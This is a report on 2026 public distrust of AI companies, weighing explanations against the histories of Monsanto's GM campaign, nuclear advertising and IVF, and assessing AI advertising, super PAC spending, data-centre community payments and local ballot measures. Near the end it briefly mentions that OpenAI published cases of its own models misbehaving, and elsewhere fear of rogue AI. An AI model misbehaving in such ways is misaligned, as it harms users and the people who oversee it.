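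Milltown also reported that only 8% of opponents live near a data centre, which would suggest that most of them have nothing at stake. But Bove gives 8% as the share of Americans who know for sure that they live near one, and Pew calculated in April that 38% live within five miles. The 8% figure seems to reflect awareness more than location. Pew also found that distance made little difference to opinion, which does not fit a purely local grievance. Miquel Vila, who leads research at the monitoring project Data Center Watch, told Bove that "what they oppose is AI", and that people see stopping data centres as the way to stop it. Annenberg's figures on AI were flat, which is evidence against his explanation for the rise in 2026, though he may be right about the most committed opponents.

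The claim that people understand AI "well enough" therefore needs qualifying. Many respondents to POLITICO's poll in early 2026 said they knew little about data centres, and a majority still supported building them. Some opponents are probably wrong about their own electricity bills. But they can still be right that nobody asked them whether they wanted the technology, and a fact sheet about water recycling can answer factual objections but not that one.

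### What would tell the explanations apart

Three of the explanations combine easily. Someone who distrusts technology companies, hears their leaders predict mass unemployment and then finds a data centre planned nearby has three reasons to be angry, and each strengthens the others. The main conflict is between Schmidt's view, which implies that opposition would shrink if everyone understood AI better, and West's, which implies that much of it would remain.

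Differences between countries might help to decide between the explanations. The greater enthusiasm for AI in Asia and Latin America is compatible with all of them. The more positive newspaper coverage in China, India and the Middle East fits the first two. Rich countries have more of the office jobs that AI threatens, which fits the fourth. Amodei's explanation would fit if people in the more enthusiastic countries also trust their companies and governments more, but a fair comparison would require asking the same people about trust, the warnings they have heard and the threat to their own jobs. The argument about power also appears outside the United States. The Indian Express' *Listen up, tech bros*, a column about Schmidt's speech, complained that companies had spent over a trillion dollars on something "no one asked for".

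Experiments could separate the explanations more cleanly, because each one, taken alone, predicts a different result.

| Would opinion of AI companies improve after... | Poor marketing | Leaders' warnings | Lost trust | Informed objection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a well-made company message about benefits? | Yes | A little | No | No |
| the same message from an independent scientist? | Yes, by about as much | A little | Yes | No |
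| six months without executives' warnings? | A little | Yes | No | No |
| a promise to cover any rise in electricity bills? | A little | No | Only if people expect someone to enforce it | Yes |

Researchers would need to choose the people in each group at random and question them again months later. The companies began a rough version of the third test in 2026, when Amodei and Altman softened their predictions about jobs. It had run only briefly by September, when Coxon resigned and his former colleagues wrote that AI could kill everyone.

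## How earlier industries tried to reassure the public

The American nuclear industry advertised for years after the Three Mile Island reactor accident of 1979, and the agricultural company Monsanto advertised genetically modified (GM) food to Europeans in 1998. Pollsters tracked public opinion through both periods. Psychologists, meanwhile, had been studying why the public and experts disagreed sharply about which technologies were dangerous.

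### Dread, unfamiliarity and trust

The psychologist Paul Slovic brought much of that research together in *Perception of risk* (1987). He and his colleagues had asked several groups of Americans to rank 30 activities and technologies by risk. College students and members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, put nuclear power first, while a panel of risk experts put it 20th. The experts' rankings followed the number of deaths each activity caused in a year. Ordinary people could also estimate deaths fairly well, but they considered more than deaths when they judged risk.

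Dread and unfamiliarity explained much of the difference. People feel the most dread about hazards that they cannot control and that could kill many at once. Hazards are most unfamiliar when they are new, invisible or poorly understood by science. Nuclear power scored high on both qualities. Slovic added that an accident with such a technology causes alarm far out of proportion to its harm, because people take it as a sign that the engineers don't fully understand the technology. Three Mile Island killed nobody at the time, yet it damaged the nuclear industry more than many deadlier accidents have damaged theirs. A company that answers fear of rogue AI by pointing out that cars kill more people is therefore unlikely to reassure anyone.

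People who can't judge a hazard for themselves have to rely on whoever manages it. In *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* (1993), Slovic blamed controversies over risk on distrust rather than public ignorance, and argued that trust is easier to destroy than to create. He asked 103 students to imagine living near a nuclear plant and to rate how much each of 45 news items would change their trust in its managers. Bad news had much more effect than good news. The only good news that raised trust substantially was the creation of a board of local citizens and environmentalists with the legal power to shut the plant down.

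Suppose one bad story reduces trust in a company as much as four good ones raise it. A company with four good stories for every bad one would then neither gain nor lose trust.

Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, found the same imbalance when they asked 396 people in Britain about GM food. In the two surveys behind *New Information and Social Trust* (2002), on nuclear power and the food supply, people's reactions depended both on whether the news was good or bad and on how much they already trusted the industry. An industry that people already distrust probably gets less credit for good news.

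### How much knowledge helps

Eric Schmidt's complaint that AI companies market their benefits badly assumes something close to the deficit model, which blames opposition on ignorance. *Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures* (Allum, Sturgis and colleagues, 2008) tested that model on 193 national surveys from 40 countries. The surveys included short quizzes, with true-or-false statements such as "lasers work by focusing sound waves", and questions about attitudes to science. The paper measured how closely quiz scores were related to attitudes among people of the same age, gender and education.

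Across all the surveys, the correlation between quiz scores and favourable attitudes was 0.08. If 100 people were lined up from most hostile to most favourable, someone who scored one standard deviation above average on the quiz, higher than about five people in six, would on average stand at about 53rd instead of 50th.

The link also varies by subject. Adding up the coefficients in the researchers' statistical model gives these estimates:

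| Attitude to | Link with general science knowledge | Link with knowledge of biology and genetics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Science in general | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| Nuclear power | 0.12 | no data |
| GM food | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Environmental science | −0.03 | 0.12 |

Knowing that the centre of the earth is hot has almost no effect on a person's view of GM food. Knowing some genetics has more, which is a reason for companies to explain their own technology instead of science in general. But the effect would still be small. Suppose that 40% of a country supports GM food and that a campaign raises everybody's knowledge of genetics by a full standard deviation, far more than any advertisement could. If attitudes follow a bell curve and the whole link comes from knowledge changing attitudes, support would rise to about 43%.

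People who know more about science tend to view it more favourably. *Testing the cultural-invariance hypothesis* (Sturgis, Brunton-Smith and colleagues, 2024) found this link in all but one of 144 countries. Knowledge may not cause all of the link, since people who like science probably learn more about it. Greenpeace's *Consumers, Food Producers and Retailers Say “No!” to Genetically Engineered Products*, a campaign briefing, cites European surveys from 1991 to 1996 in which knowledge of genetic engineering and scepticism about it rose together. One British study that Allum and colleagues reviewed found that well-informed people held both the most positive and the most negative views of agricultural biotechnology. Teaching people about a technology can make both its supporters and its opponents more certain of their views.

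### Monsanto in Britain, 1998

In 1996 Monsanto began sending Europe soya beans that it had modified to survive its own weedkiller, Roundup. The beans arrived mixed with ordinary soya, so shoppers couldn't choose to avoid them. Two years later the company spent £1 million on a three-month campaign in the British press, including full-page newspaper advertisements. Monbiot (1998) quoted its stated aim of encouraging "a positive understanding of food biotechnology" in *Counter Spun*, a hostile column published at the launch. One advertisement called the subject "a matter of opinions" and said Monsanto thought people should hear them all. The campaign also invited readers to contact the company's opponents, according to Marketing Week's *Monsanto ad to face ASA investigation*. Anthropic's invitation in 2026 to send in hard questions is similar in spirit.

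Monsanto had hired Stan Greenberg, a pollster for Bill Clinton and Tony Blair, to measure opinion. *Public rejects genetically modified food* (McCarthy, 1998) reports that his findings were leaked to Greenpeace and that Monsanto confirmed they were genuine. The share of Britons who found GM ingredients unacceptable had risen from 35% in 1997 to 44% before the summer of 1998 and 51% afterwards. BioWorld (1998) gives the 1997 figure as 38%, and reports that the share who were extremely negative had grown from 20% to a third. Greenberg wrote that the collapse of public support had "overwhelmed" the campaign.

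These numbers can't show that the advertisements backfired, though critics have treated them as proof. Opposition had already risen by six to nine points before the campaign began, and it rose by seven more while the campaign ran. *GM Food Opposition Continues* (2003), by the polling organisation MORI, reports that half of Britons opposed GM food as early as December 1996 and 58% did in early June 1998, just as the advertisements were starting. In 1998 the Prince of Wales attacked GM food twice, and the government's wildlife agency asked for a three-year halt to commercial planting. The advertisements clearly did not stop opposition from growing, but it might have grown by more or by less without them.

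Monsanto had also aimed at a narrower audience than the public, which Greenberg called Britain's "elite networks". Of the members of parliament he surveyed, 70% reacted positively to GM foods. McCarthy gives no earlier figure, so it is unclear whether the campaign influenced their views. Their goodwill didn't help Monsanto for long, because shoppers and supermarkets had more immediate power over what was sold.

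Telling Greenberg's focus groups that British food safety agencies had approved the seed reduced their support for it, according to edie's *Leaked memo shows “collapse of public support” for GM crops*. In 1996, after years of assuring the public that beef was safe, British ministers had conceded that "mad cow disease" had probably spread to people. Hearing about the agencies' approval may have reminded the focus groups of that episode.

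The advertisements also wrongly claimed that Monsanto had tested its crops rigorously throughout its 20-year history in biotechnology. Before 1983, its research had not covered the crops' effects on people or the environment. The Advertising Standards Authority upheld four complaints against the company and dismissed the rest, according to The Independent's *Watchdog tells Monsanto to stop making GM safety claim*. Monsanto (1999) apologised to anyone it had misled and said it had perhaps not allowed enough for cultural differences between Britain and the United States. The company was trying to win trust, and a ruling against its safety claims was the kind of bad news that Slovic's students had weighed most heavily.

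Supermarkets then began dropping GM ingredients, which the advertising was supposed to prevent. The frozen-food chain Iceland removed them from its own products in 1998 and other chains followed, mainly to protect their competitive position, according to Gaskell (2000), in *Agricultural Biotechnology and Public Attitudes in the European Union*. Shoppers in Gaskell's focus groups took this as confirmation that they had been eating unsafe food for years without being told. In June 1999 most European environment ministers agreed to stop approving new GM crops. That year Robert Shapiro, Monsanto's chief executive, admitted to a Greenpeace conference that the company had "irritated and antagonised more people than it had persuaded", according to The Irish Times' *Monsanto comes clean at a forum of its foes*.

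### Other messengers, and a benefit people could see

Genetic engineering fared better in Switzerland. In June 1998, the month Monsanto's British campaign began, Swiss voters rejected a proposed ban on it by two to one. *Selling a Revolution* (Holder, 1999), written by a campaigner against GM food who had no reason to flatter the other side, credited the result to a coalition of scientists, medical workers, patients' groups and farmers, with the companies in the background. Young researchers argued for their work in the street, and Nobel laureates appeared at press conferences.

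The coalition had better spokespeople and also a better case, because it could talk about medicine. In Gaskell's surveys, opponents of GM food rose from 39% of Europeans with a settled view in 1996 to 53% in 1999. Opponents of using genetic engineering to make medicines rose only from 9% to 13%, even though many supporters thought it risky. Gaskell concluded that people will accept a risk if they see a use for the product. GM food offered farmers easier weed control, but it didn't offer shoppers better taste or lower prices. The industry's argument about feeding poor countries persuaded few shoppers who already had plenty of food.

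In the Netherlands, Monsanto worked more quietly. Its Dutch consultants, one of whom had worked for Friends of the Earth, helped brief ministries and journalists before the GM soya arrived, so that the subject would be old news by then. By 1999 only 25% of Dutch people with a settled view opposed GM food, compared with 53% in Britain. The two countries differ in many other ways, so the briefings may not explain the gap. The tactic also depended on keeping the subject dull, which AI companies can no longer do.

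British opinion softened later, after the advertising had ended. Gaskell, Allum and colleagues (2003), in *Climate change for biotechnology*, found more optimism and less opposition after 1999, and Times Higher Education's *Good and bad crops* describes a public split evenly on GM food. In MORI's June 2003 survey, by contrast, 14% were in support, 46% were opposed and 33% took neither side. Gaskell's earlier work had counted only people with a settled view, and if the later study did the same, that would explain some of the gap. By MORI's count, people were moving from opposition to indecision rather than to support.

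### Nuclear advertising after Three Mile Island

American support for nuclear power was slipping before a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down on 28 March 1979. In Harris polls, supporters outnumbered opponents by three to one in the mid-1970s and by two to one in October 1978, according to Resources' *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island*. In one poll soon after the accident, 42% of Americans said it made them less inclined to support nuclear power and 42% said it made no difference, while only 23% wanted every plant closed, according to HuffPost's *Energy Solution or Accident Waiting to Happen*. The 1980 review of more than 40 polls concluded that support had not eroded.

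That verdict came too early. Eugene Rosa of Washington State University later analysed 26 years of polling on whether to build new nuclear plants. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Pragmatic Concerns Fuel Nuclear Support*, he found strong support until the late 1970s, a fairly even split after the accident, and then a marked rise in opposition in the early 1980s. He linked much of that rise to the build-up of nuclear weapons in Europe. A poll taken within weeks of a frightening event can miss how opinion changes over the next three years. The same caution applies to the small shifts American pollsters recorded after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic.

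The nuclear industry's leaders blamed poor communication during the accident and created a body to do better, according to *How to Make Advertising about Nuclear Energy Effective* (Bisconti, 2021). Bisconti ran the body's research. It began advertising in 1983, on national television and in magazines such as *Time* and *National Geographic*. Aduss and Bisconti, who both worked there, wrote that the advertising was aimed at opinion leaders but reached about 160 million Americans an average of ten times a year.

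The best-known advertisements hardly mentioned reactor safety. Donella Meadows (1987), an environmental scientist and a critic of the campaign, described one in which a cartoon man with a candle faced a wall of OPEC oil barrels under a headline about not "reliving a nightmare". A television spot showed money bags dropping on a desert to represent what America spent on foreign oil. A week later, Meadows wrote that ABC and NBC had stopped showing it until the sponsors answered complaints about its accuracy. In 1989 the group explained that when it defined the need for nuclear energy, people understood the message better and "felt good about supporting" it, according to Click Americana's *How nuclear power was promoted in America in the 70s & 80s*.

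There is little evidence that the nuclear industry's advertising campaign changed opinion much. Support for nuclear power fell most sharply before the campaign or in its first years. Accounts of how the 1986 Chernobyl disaster affected opinion conflict. Rosa's data showed little effect, Physics and Society (2001) describes it as the event that fixed a large majority in opposition, and Bisconti Research's *Talking about Nuclear Power Plant Safety* reports only a slight dip in support that had reversed by the autumn. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Is Increasingly Ambivalent Toward Nuclear Power, Poll Says*, support was ten points lower in 1999 than in 1989, opposition was unchanged at about one in three, and the share of people undecided had doubled. The advertising may have kept opposition from growing further, but it did not make the public want new plants.

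Reassuring the public could not by itself have revived the American nuclear industry after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. According to Time's *Four years after the big scare, nuclear power remains troubled* (1983), no American utility had ordered a reactor since 1978, and utilities cancelled 97 orders between 1972 and 1983, about half of them before the accident. Reactors had become expensive, and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than planners had expected.

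Support has since recovered to a record high, according to Bisconti Research's *Public Opinion and Communications about Nuclear Energy*. Although Bisconti Research works for the industry and has reason to credit communication, it attributes the rise and fall in support to how much people thought the country needed the energy and, lately, to concern about the climate. The advertisements of the 1980s also argued that the country needed the energy, but energy had already dropped off the public agenda by 1982, and the argument worked better once events supported it.

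### Test-tube babies

In vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body and place the embryo in the womb, also once frightened people. In a 1969 Harris poll, most Americans thought producing babies this way would be against God's will. Theologians and some leading biologists warned against it in the early 1970s, and Britain's Medical Research Council refused to fund Robert Edwards and Patrick Steptoe's work on it. Louise Brown, the first baby conceived through IVF, was born in England on 25 July 1978. Within weeks, Gallup found that about 60% of Americans favoured the procedure. In 2024, it found that 82% considered IVF morally acceptable.

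No industry campaign made the public more accepting of in vitro fertilization. The message changed from warnings about deformed children and human hatcheries to photographs of a healthy baby because Louise Brown was born in 1978. Polls from 1969 and 1978 can't show how much her birth alone changed public opinion, because pollsters asked different questions each time and opinion may have softened somewhat before she was born.

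Rules on IVF came later, when a British committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock proposed a licensing authority in 1984. Parliament created one in 1990 and banned keeping embryos in the laboratory for more than 14 days. The United States has never had an equivalent national regulator, and Americans accepted IVF anyway, which suggests that people accepted it mainly because they could see its benefit. In Britain the rules probably mattered more for embryo research, whose beneficiaries were less obvious. The House of Commons voted 238 to 66 in 1985 for a bill that would have banned such research, but the bill ran out of time. In 1990 the Commons approved licensed research by a large majority, days after doctors announced the first pregnancies from embryos screened for inherited disease. Members had both a limit on research and evidence of its benefit to consider, so the vote doesn't show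 which persuaded them.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

AI's visible usefulness has not been enough to reassure Americans, whose opinion of it has worsened as their use of it has grown. Hundreds of millions of people already use AI, most of them by choice. Its benefits are easier for users to see, as with IVF, than those of GM soya, which gave shoppers nothing they could notice, or nuclear reactors, which people don't use directly. But the couples who took the risk of IVF were also the ones who got the child, whereas AI can help one person write an email faster while another may lose the job of writing it.

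The fears about IVF were also ones that experience could settle. Each healthy child was evidence that the next would be healthy, and after some thousands of births the worst predictions were plainly wrong. Years of safe chatbots are weaker evidence about a much more capable future system, because people fear what it could do that today's systems cannot.

Monsanto called its crops safe, and the nuclear industry preferred to talk about oil. In both cases the warnings came from campaigners and journalists, and the companies could at least try to answer them. In AI, some of the most alarming statements come from the chief executives who also buy the advertising, and neither earlier campaign offers a precedent for that. Admitting danger might make a company's other statements easier to believe, particularly if the company also gives something up. It might instead remind people of what they were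 afraid of, as the regulators' approval did in Greenberg's focus groups.

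## What AI advertising, political spending and local payments have achieved

Since 2025, AI companies and their investors have run television commercials, financed election campaigns and offered money to towns that might host data centres. The available figures on the results mostly cover sales, election wins and local votes. No published study has compared trust in AI companies between people these efforts reached and similar people they did not.

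### Commercials at the Super Bowl

Seven AI services advertised during the Super Bowl on 8 February 2026, up from one the year before, according to EMARKETER's *AI services beat beer and auto brands in Super Bowl engagement* (2026). OpenAI promoted its coding tools with the line "You can just build things". Google's ad showed a mother and son using its Gemini model to try out designs for a new home. Anthropic's comic ads about sponsored chatbot answers ended with "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude", according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI, Google, Amazon, and Meta Made AI the Star*.

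System1, an advertising research firm, gives commercials a star rating based on viewers' recorded emotions, which is meant to predict long-term growth in market share. In its *America’s Favorite Super Bowl LX Ads*, commercials with an AI message averaged 2.1 stars, compared with 2.7 for all the commercials, some of which cost $10 million to air. The overall average had been 3.0 a year earlier, and System1 blamed technology advertisers for the drop. AI commercials can explain less than half of it, because they were only 18% of the total and the others averaged about 2.8.

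Other measures gave different winners. EDO, which tracks how many people search for a brand or visit its site after a commercial, found that a spot for ai.com had about nine times the median effect. Kellogg School's *The Kellogg Bowl* (2026) reports that a panel at Northwestern University's business school gave ai.com a low grade, put Google first and marked Anthropic highly. Neither result shows much about persuasion. An offer of free crisps scored 7.1 times the median on EDO's measure (EDO, 2026), and UVA Darden's *From AI to Americana* (2026) points out that people can like a commercial that does not achieve what the advertiser wanted. System1 and EDO sell their measurements to advertisers, so they have an interest in presenting them as good predictors.

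The best evidence of commercial success is for Anthropic's Super Bowl ad. After the game, Claude's daily users rose 11% and visits to its site rose 6.5%, while ChatGPT's daily users rose 2.7% and Gemini's 1.4%. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Claude Got 11% User Boost from Super Bowl Ad* attributes these figures to a CNBC report on data analysed by the French bank BNP Paribas. Appfigures' *Claude's Super Bowl Bet Paid Off* (2026) found that Claude's downloads were still climbing almost two weeks later. But Claude had far fewer users than its rivals, so a modest number of new users could produce a large percentage increase. If it had started with a hypothetical 10 million daily users, an 11% rise would be 1.1 million people, less than 1% of the 125 million Americans who watched the game.

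A commercial can also win customers for one company without improving the industry's reputation. Anthropic's own research, which TechRepublic mentions, found that the average consumer had not settled on an AI provider. Its films attracted undecided consumers by warning that other chatbots would soon try to sell them things. This warning may well have helped Claude while making chatbots in general look less trustworthy.

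### Emotional commercials

OpenAI had already begun a gentler campaign for ChatGPT in 2025, with seven short films about ordinary life. In "Dish", a young man cooks pasta for a date after asking for a recipe that says "I like you, but I want to play it cool". Mother Jones' *How chatbot ads distort reality* (2026) notes that nobody in the films uses a phone or computer, so the chatbot seems a natural part of trying to do anything. An earlier Google commercial showed the technology in use, with a father asking Gemini to write his daughter's letter to an Olympic athlete. Google withdrew it because so many people disliked the idea of a machine writing the letter.

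In June 2026 OpenAI moved to retro-style advertising to make its brand better known before a possible share sale, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Embraces Retro Ads To Humanize AI Ahead Of IPO* (2026). Search Engine Journal's *The Gap Between AI’s Heartwarming Ads And Its Real Goal* contrasts AI companies' homely ads with what they sell to businesses. OpenAI tells business customers that its GPT-5.5 model matched or beat human professionals 84.9% of the time in a test covering 44 occupations. Both messages can be true, since the same model can suggest a recipe and do a specialist's work, but the homely ads are unlikely to reassure people who fear for their jobs.

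No public evidence shows that these films changed opinion of AI. Pew found no rise in excitement about AI between June 2025 and June 2026, although other news could have hidden a small gain from the films.

Anthropic's July film of burning houses and tombstones drew 3.3 million views on X within days, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's New AI Ad Is So Disturbing*. Some viewers asked why the company was always trying to scare people, while one called the film beautiful and truthful, according to NDTV's *Thought It Was Satire* (2026). People who post about an ad are not a fair sample of those who saw it. IBTimes UK also reports that some marketing analysts compared the film to the confessional tone banks adopted after the 2008 financial crisis, but they offered no data from the AI industry. No AI company has published a test of whether such films affect trust, which it could run by showing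 one in randomly chosen cities and then surveying people both there and in other cities.

### Campaign money in the 2026 midterms

Leading the Future is a network of super PACs, American campaign groups that may raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. It began in August 2025 with about $100 million, and it campaigns for light regulation and a single national set of AI rules that would override state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife Anna are also among its biggest donors, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

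Its main rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Dario Amodei gave it $1 million, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). Anthropic gave $40 million to a related non-profit, according to *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), though Sledge reports that the company barred the non-profit from spending its gifts on elections. The contest over regulation was therefore partly between people who had made their money in rival AI companies.

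The side that wanted light regulation spent $27.9 million, compared with $44.4 million for groups that wanted stricter rules, according to Gage, who runs the Higher Ground Institute. The second figure includes groups that drew on tech workers, teachers' unions and Democratic Party donors. One of them, Tomorrow Together, spent $6.5 million, according to Riccardi in *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda before 2028*.

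The most expensive race was the June primary for the Democratic candidate in New York's 12th congressional district. Leading the Future, the industry network, spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had helped to write the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety and did not clearly disagree with him about AI. The AI groups spent more cautiously after the primaries. In late October Sledge calculated from official filings that only 5% of their direct spending had gone on contested general-election races.

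The candidate Leading the Future backed most heavily in the general election lost on 3 November. Two super PACs linked to the group had spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, the Republican senator for South Carolina. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won in a state that President Trump had carried by 18 points in 2024. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, published in the AI policy newsletter *Transformer*, Hashim (2026) wrote that the industry's groups had little success while those favouring safety rules "won big".

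The split by party suggests a simpler explanation. The table counts the general-election candidates Gage names as backed by each network. It excludes the safe seats where Leading the Future spent most of its money in the autumn.

| Network | Democrats who won | Republicans who won |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leading the Future | 1 of 1 | 0 of 3 |
| Public First | 4 of 4 | 1 of 5 |

Democrats won regardless of which network supported them, and Republicans mostly lost. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that in Florida's 25th district the Public First network supported the Republican, Scott Singer, while the Leading the Future network had spent more than $300,000 helping the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, in his primary. Moskowitz won. Voters who wanted to punish the industry in that race would have had to choose the Republican.

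The same caution applies to the claim by Tomorrow Together and another group, Guardrails Alliance, that all 11 of the candidates they campaigned against lost. Jon Husted, the Republican senator for Ohio, is on both groups' lists, so they opposed 10 people, nine of them Republicans. Democrats took more than 40 House seats from Republicans that night, and Gage herself warns that the effects of the money and the national swing are hard to separate. Nobody has published an estimate of how many votes the spending moved.

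Gage cites an NBC exit poll in which 56% of voters said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. But people tend to rate an issue as important when a question names it, and few voters had put AI among their top issues in June. Hashim judged that AI had decided people's votes only in some local races and ballot measures.

The money may still have affected politicians. Hashim expects members of Congress to be less afraid of the industry's groups now, which would defeat the purpose of a fund meant to discourage regulation. Leading the Future reported no new donations for the third quarter (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*), and in October Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. The network finished with just over $20 million unspent. It says that it is committed for several election cycles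 and that 2028 will be the real test.

### What companies offered to towns

By the summer of 2026, large majorities in several polls opposed having data centres nearby, and companies began to offer far more to the places where they wanted to build. In July about 1,000 people came to an OpenAI open house near Savannah, Georgia, where staff answered questions about electricity bills and water while protesters outside held signs such as "You can't drink data!!!". In August Meta announced a $1 billion fund for towns with its data centres, compared with about $94 million for an earlier programme.

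Besides cash, Meta promised a job on a data-centre construction site to everyone who finished its free five-week training course. It also promised to restore more water than it uses by 2030, and twice as much in places that are short of water. The *Wall Street Journal* reported these details in an article that Mint republished as *Inside Big Tech’s frantic race to quell the growing backlash to AI*. Other offers appear in Hoplamazian (2026), in *Want an Animal Shelter?*, and in Tom's Hardware's *Maryland data center developers offer residents biggest-ever US community benefits package*.

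| Place | Offer | Who made it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Effingham County, Georgia | $80 million in investment and up to $71 million in coding credits for students | OpenAI |
| Saline, Michigan | $10 million towards a recreation centre with a lazy river | OpenAI, Oracle and others |
| Ellis County, Texas | $15 million animal shelter | Compass Datacenters |
| Frederick County, Maryland | $110 million, including a $30 million primary school | Developers awaiting approval |
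| Hazle Township, Pennsylvania | $10,000 for every household | NorthPoint Development, if it may build |

These sums are large for a town but small for the companies. Amazon has also promised $1 billion, and Google says its local programmes will reach that total by the end of 2027. Amazon, Google and Microsoft together expect to spend more than $600 billion on construction and equipment this year, according to the Associated Press's *AI data centers turn politically toxic as tech giants court skeptical communities* (2026).

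Tax terms can matter more than gifts. The Maryland project would pay a reported $215 million a year in property tax once it was finished. If the county halved that tax in exchange for the $110 million school-and-recreation deal, the developers would recover the cost of the deal in about a year. Google's recent promise to pay full property taxes on its new sites, and Microsoft's decision to give up some tax breaks, may therefore be worth more to residents than gifts such as a swimming pool.

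Taxes also paid for bonuses of up to $50,000 for teachers in Richland Parish, Louisiana, where Meta is building a data centre. Hoplamazian describes the bonuses as coming from Meta, but according to Mint they came from sales tax on the construction, so they may shrink when the building is finished.

Companies also changed some of the practices that people complained about. Microsoft, Google and Amazon stopped making local officials sign agreements to keep projects secret, and several companies signed a White House pledge to pay for the electricity their sites need. But the Associated Press also reports that several Senate Democrats accused the companies of not paying the full cost of extending the grid.

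There is no good measurement of whether the offers reduce opposition. Data Center Watch counted a record number of blocked and delayed projects in the first quarter of 2026 and continued opposition to dozens of projects in the second. Most of the big pledges came later, so those counts can't show whether the pledges worked. In *A $10,000 Bribe to Build a Data Center*, which Lieberman and Dalton made for the advocacy outlet More Perfect Union, some Pennsylvania residents said they would take the money and others said it was not worth it. Annmarie Parks would have loved $10,000 but did not believe the developers would keep their promises. Her answer suggests that a payment works less well on people who already distrust the company, but a few street interviews cannot show how common that reaction is.

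### The votes of 3 November

On 3 November 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures about data centres and sided against the industry in 40 of them. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, classified the measures for Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American elections, and CNBC reached the same total.

| What voters decided | Measures | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
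| Full or partial bans | 17 | Approved |
| Six-month pauses | 3 | Approved |
| Zoning rules, a public vote on large projects, or financial guarantees | 5 | Approved |
| Non-binding statements against data centres | 2 | Approved |
| Non-binding statements in favour | 7 | Rejected |
| Rezoning and other steps to allow particular projects | 6 | Rejected |
| Extra review of developments in Harwood, North Dakota | 1 | Rejected |

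The industry's one win was in Harwood, where voters rejected an additional review, according to Bonatesta. Javaid (2026), in *From data centers to abortion*, described Harwood as the only place that approved data centres, but rejecting a review is not quite the same as approving a data centre.

The results are lopsided partly because a majority decides each vote. If an average of 70% of voters in these places opposed data centres, with a standard deviation of 10 points between towns, about 98% of the towns, or 40 out of 41, would have a majority against. Nearly every town could therefore vote against data centres even if three in ten people in a typical town voted the other way. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) cites a poll in Ohio, where 21 of the votes were held, in which 71% of respondents supported a temporary ban on new data centres.

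The 41 places also do not represent the whole country. Measures tend to reach the ballot where a project has already caused a dispute, and four of those in the table concerned separate pieces of land in one Ohio town, Wilmington. But unlike an answer to an opinion poll, a vote for a ban meant giving up tax revenue and perhaps a new school.

These votes measure consent to a building more directly than trust in AI. Trapnell lists voters' worries as water, electricity, land, noise and pressure on local utilities, all of which would also apply to a data centre that did not run AI. Teri Barren, a Pennsylvania resident, told Lieberman that she had "nothing against AI" but that one township did not need 56 data centres. Someone else might distrust every AI company and still vote for a data centre because it would help fund the local school. Some measures also left room for agreement. Voters in Perry,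 Ohio, did not ban large data centres, but required developers who want certain tax breaks to give the community financial guarantees.

The votes can't show that the companies' payments failed either, because nobody has compared towns that received offers with similar towns that did not. Votes on three more local measures, two in Clarksville, Arkansas, and one in Mandan, North Dakota, were due in December.

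### Whether the benefits need more time

The industry can reasonably say that voters judged its new approach before feeling any of its effects. Meta announced its fund less than three months before the election, and Amazon published its commitments in October. The Maryland project would pay its full taxes only when complete, and Meta's water target is for 2030. In the Louisiana parish, however, the gains for teachers came before the data centre was finished, and Mark Zuckerberg offered them as evidence of what other places could expect.

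If that argument is right, pollsters should find that support for data centres rises in places that have received the money and stays flat in similar places that are still waiting. Pew found that people who live near a data centre hold much the same views as everyone else. This is mildly discouraging for the industry, although most of those sites predate the large payments.

J.B. Branch, who works on AI policy at the consumer group Public Citizen, thinks time will not help. In *Brace yourself for the AI public relations blitz* (2026), he argued that companies were treating a problem of accountability as one of public relations. His examples were Meta's training course, Anthropic's Claude Corps, which places young people in non-profits to spread the use of AI, and an OpenAI and Microsoft scheme to train teachers. He accepted that these might help some people, but thought none of them could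 repair trust after two decades of harmful social media, the use of artists' work without permission, and layoffs.

Branch describes the reasons for distrust well, but his claim that no programme could repair it is untested, as are the companies' hopes. Ben Green of the University of Michigan made a narrower objection, telling the *Journal* that companies promise to be good neighbours while fighting laws that would pause or regulate construction. Residents can check his claim against lobbying records. Kathryn Hoffman, whose environmental group has sued over two possible Google sites in Minnesota, said she sees more publicity from Google but no more disclosure of the critical details of its plans.

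Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, accepts part of the criticism. He told the *Journal* that messages without substance can shift opinion only so far, because "people are smart" and will find information for themselves. Hoffman would find it useful for residents to have details of a planned site that they can read before deciding on it.

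## Whether disclosure and restraint earn more trust than persuasion

People who live near a planned data centre want facts they can check before they decide, and in 2026 AI companies began to offer the wider public something similar. OpenAI published cases in which its own models had misbehaved, and OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed some of their training and promised to let outsiders inspect their work. Unlike advertisements, which only cost money, these acts can also delay a company's work, damage its reputation or reduce its control, so they might persuade people whom advertisements don't.

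### What makes an act convincing

Economists call an act a costly signal if it would be too burdensome for someone who did not mean what they said. Michael Spence developed the idea in 1973 using the example of hiring. A degree can show an employer that an applicant is able, even if it taught her nothing useful, as long as less able people would find it too hard to finish.

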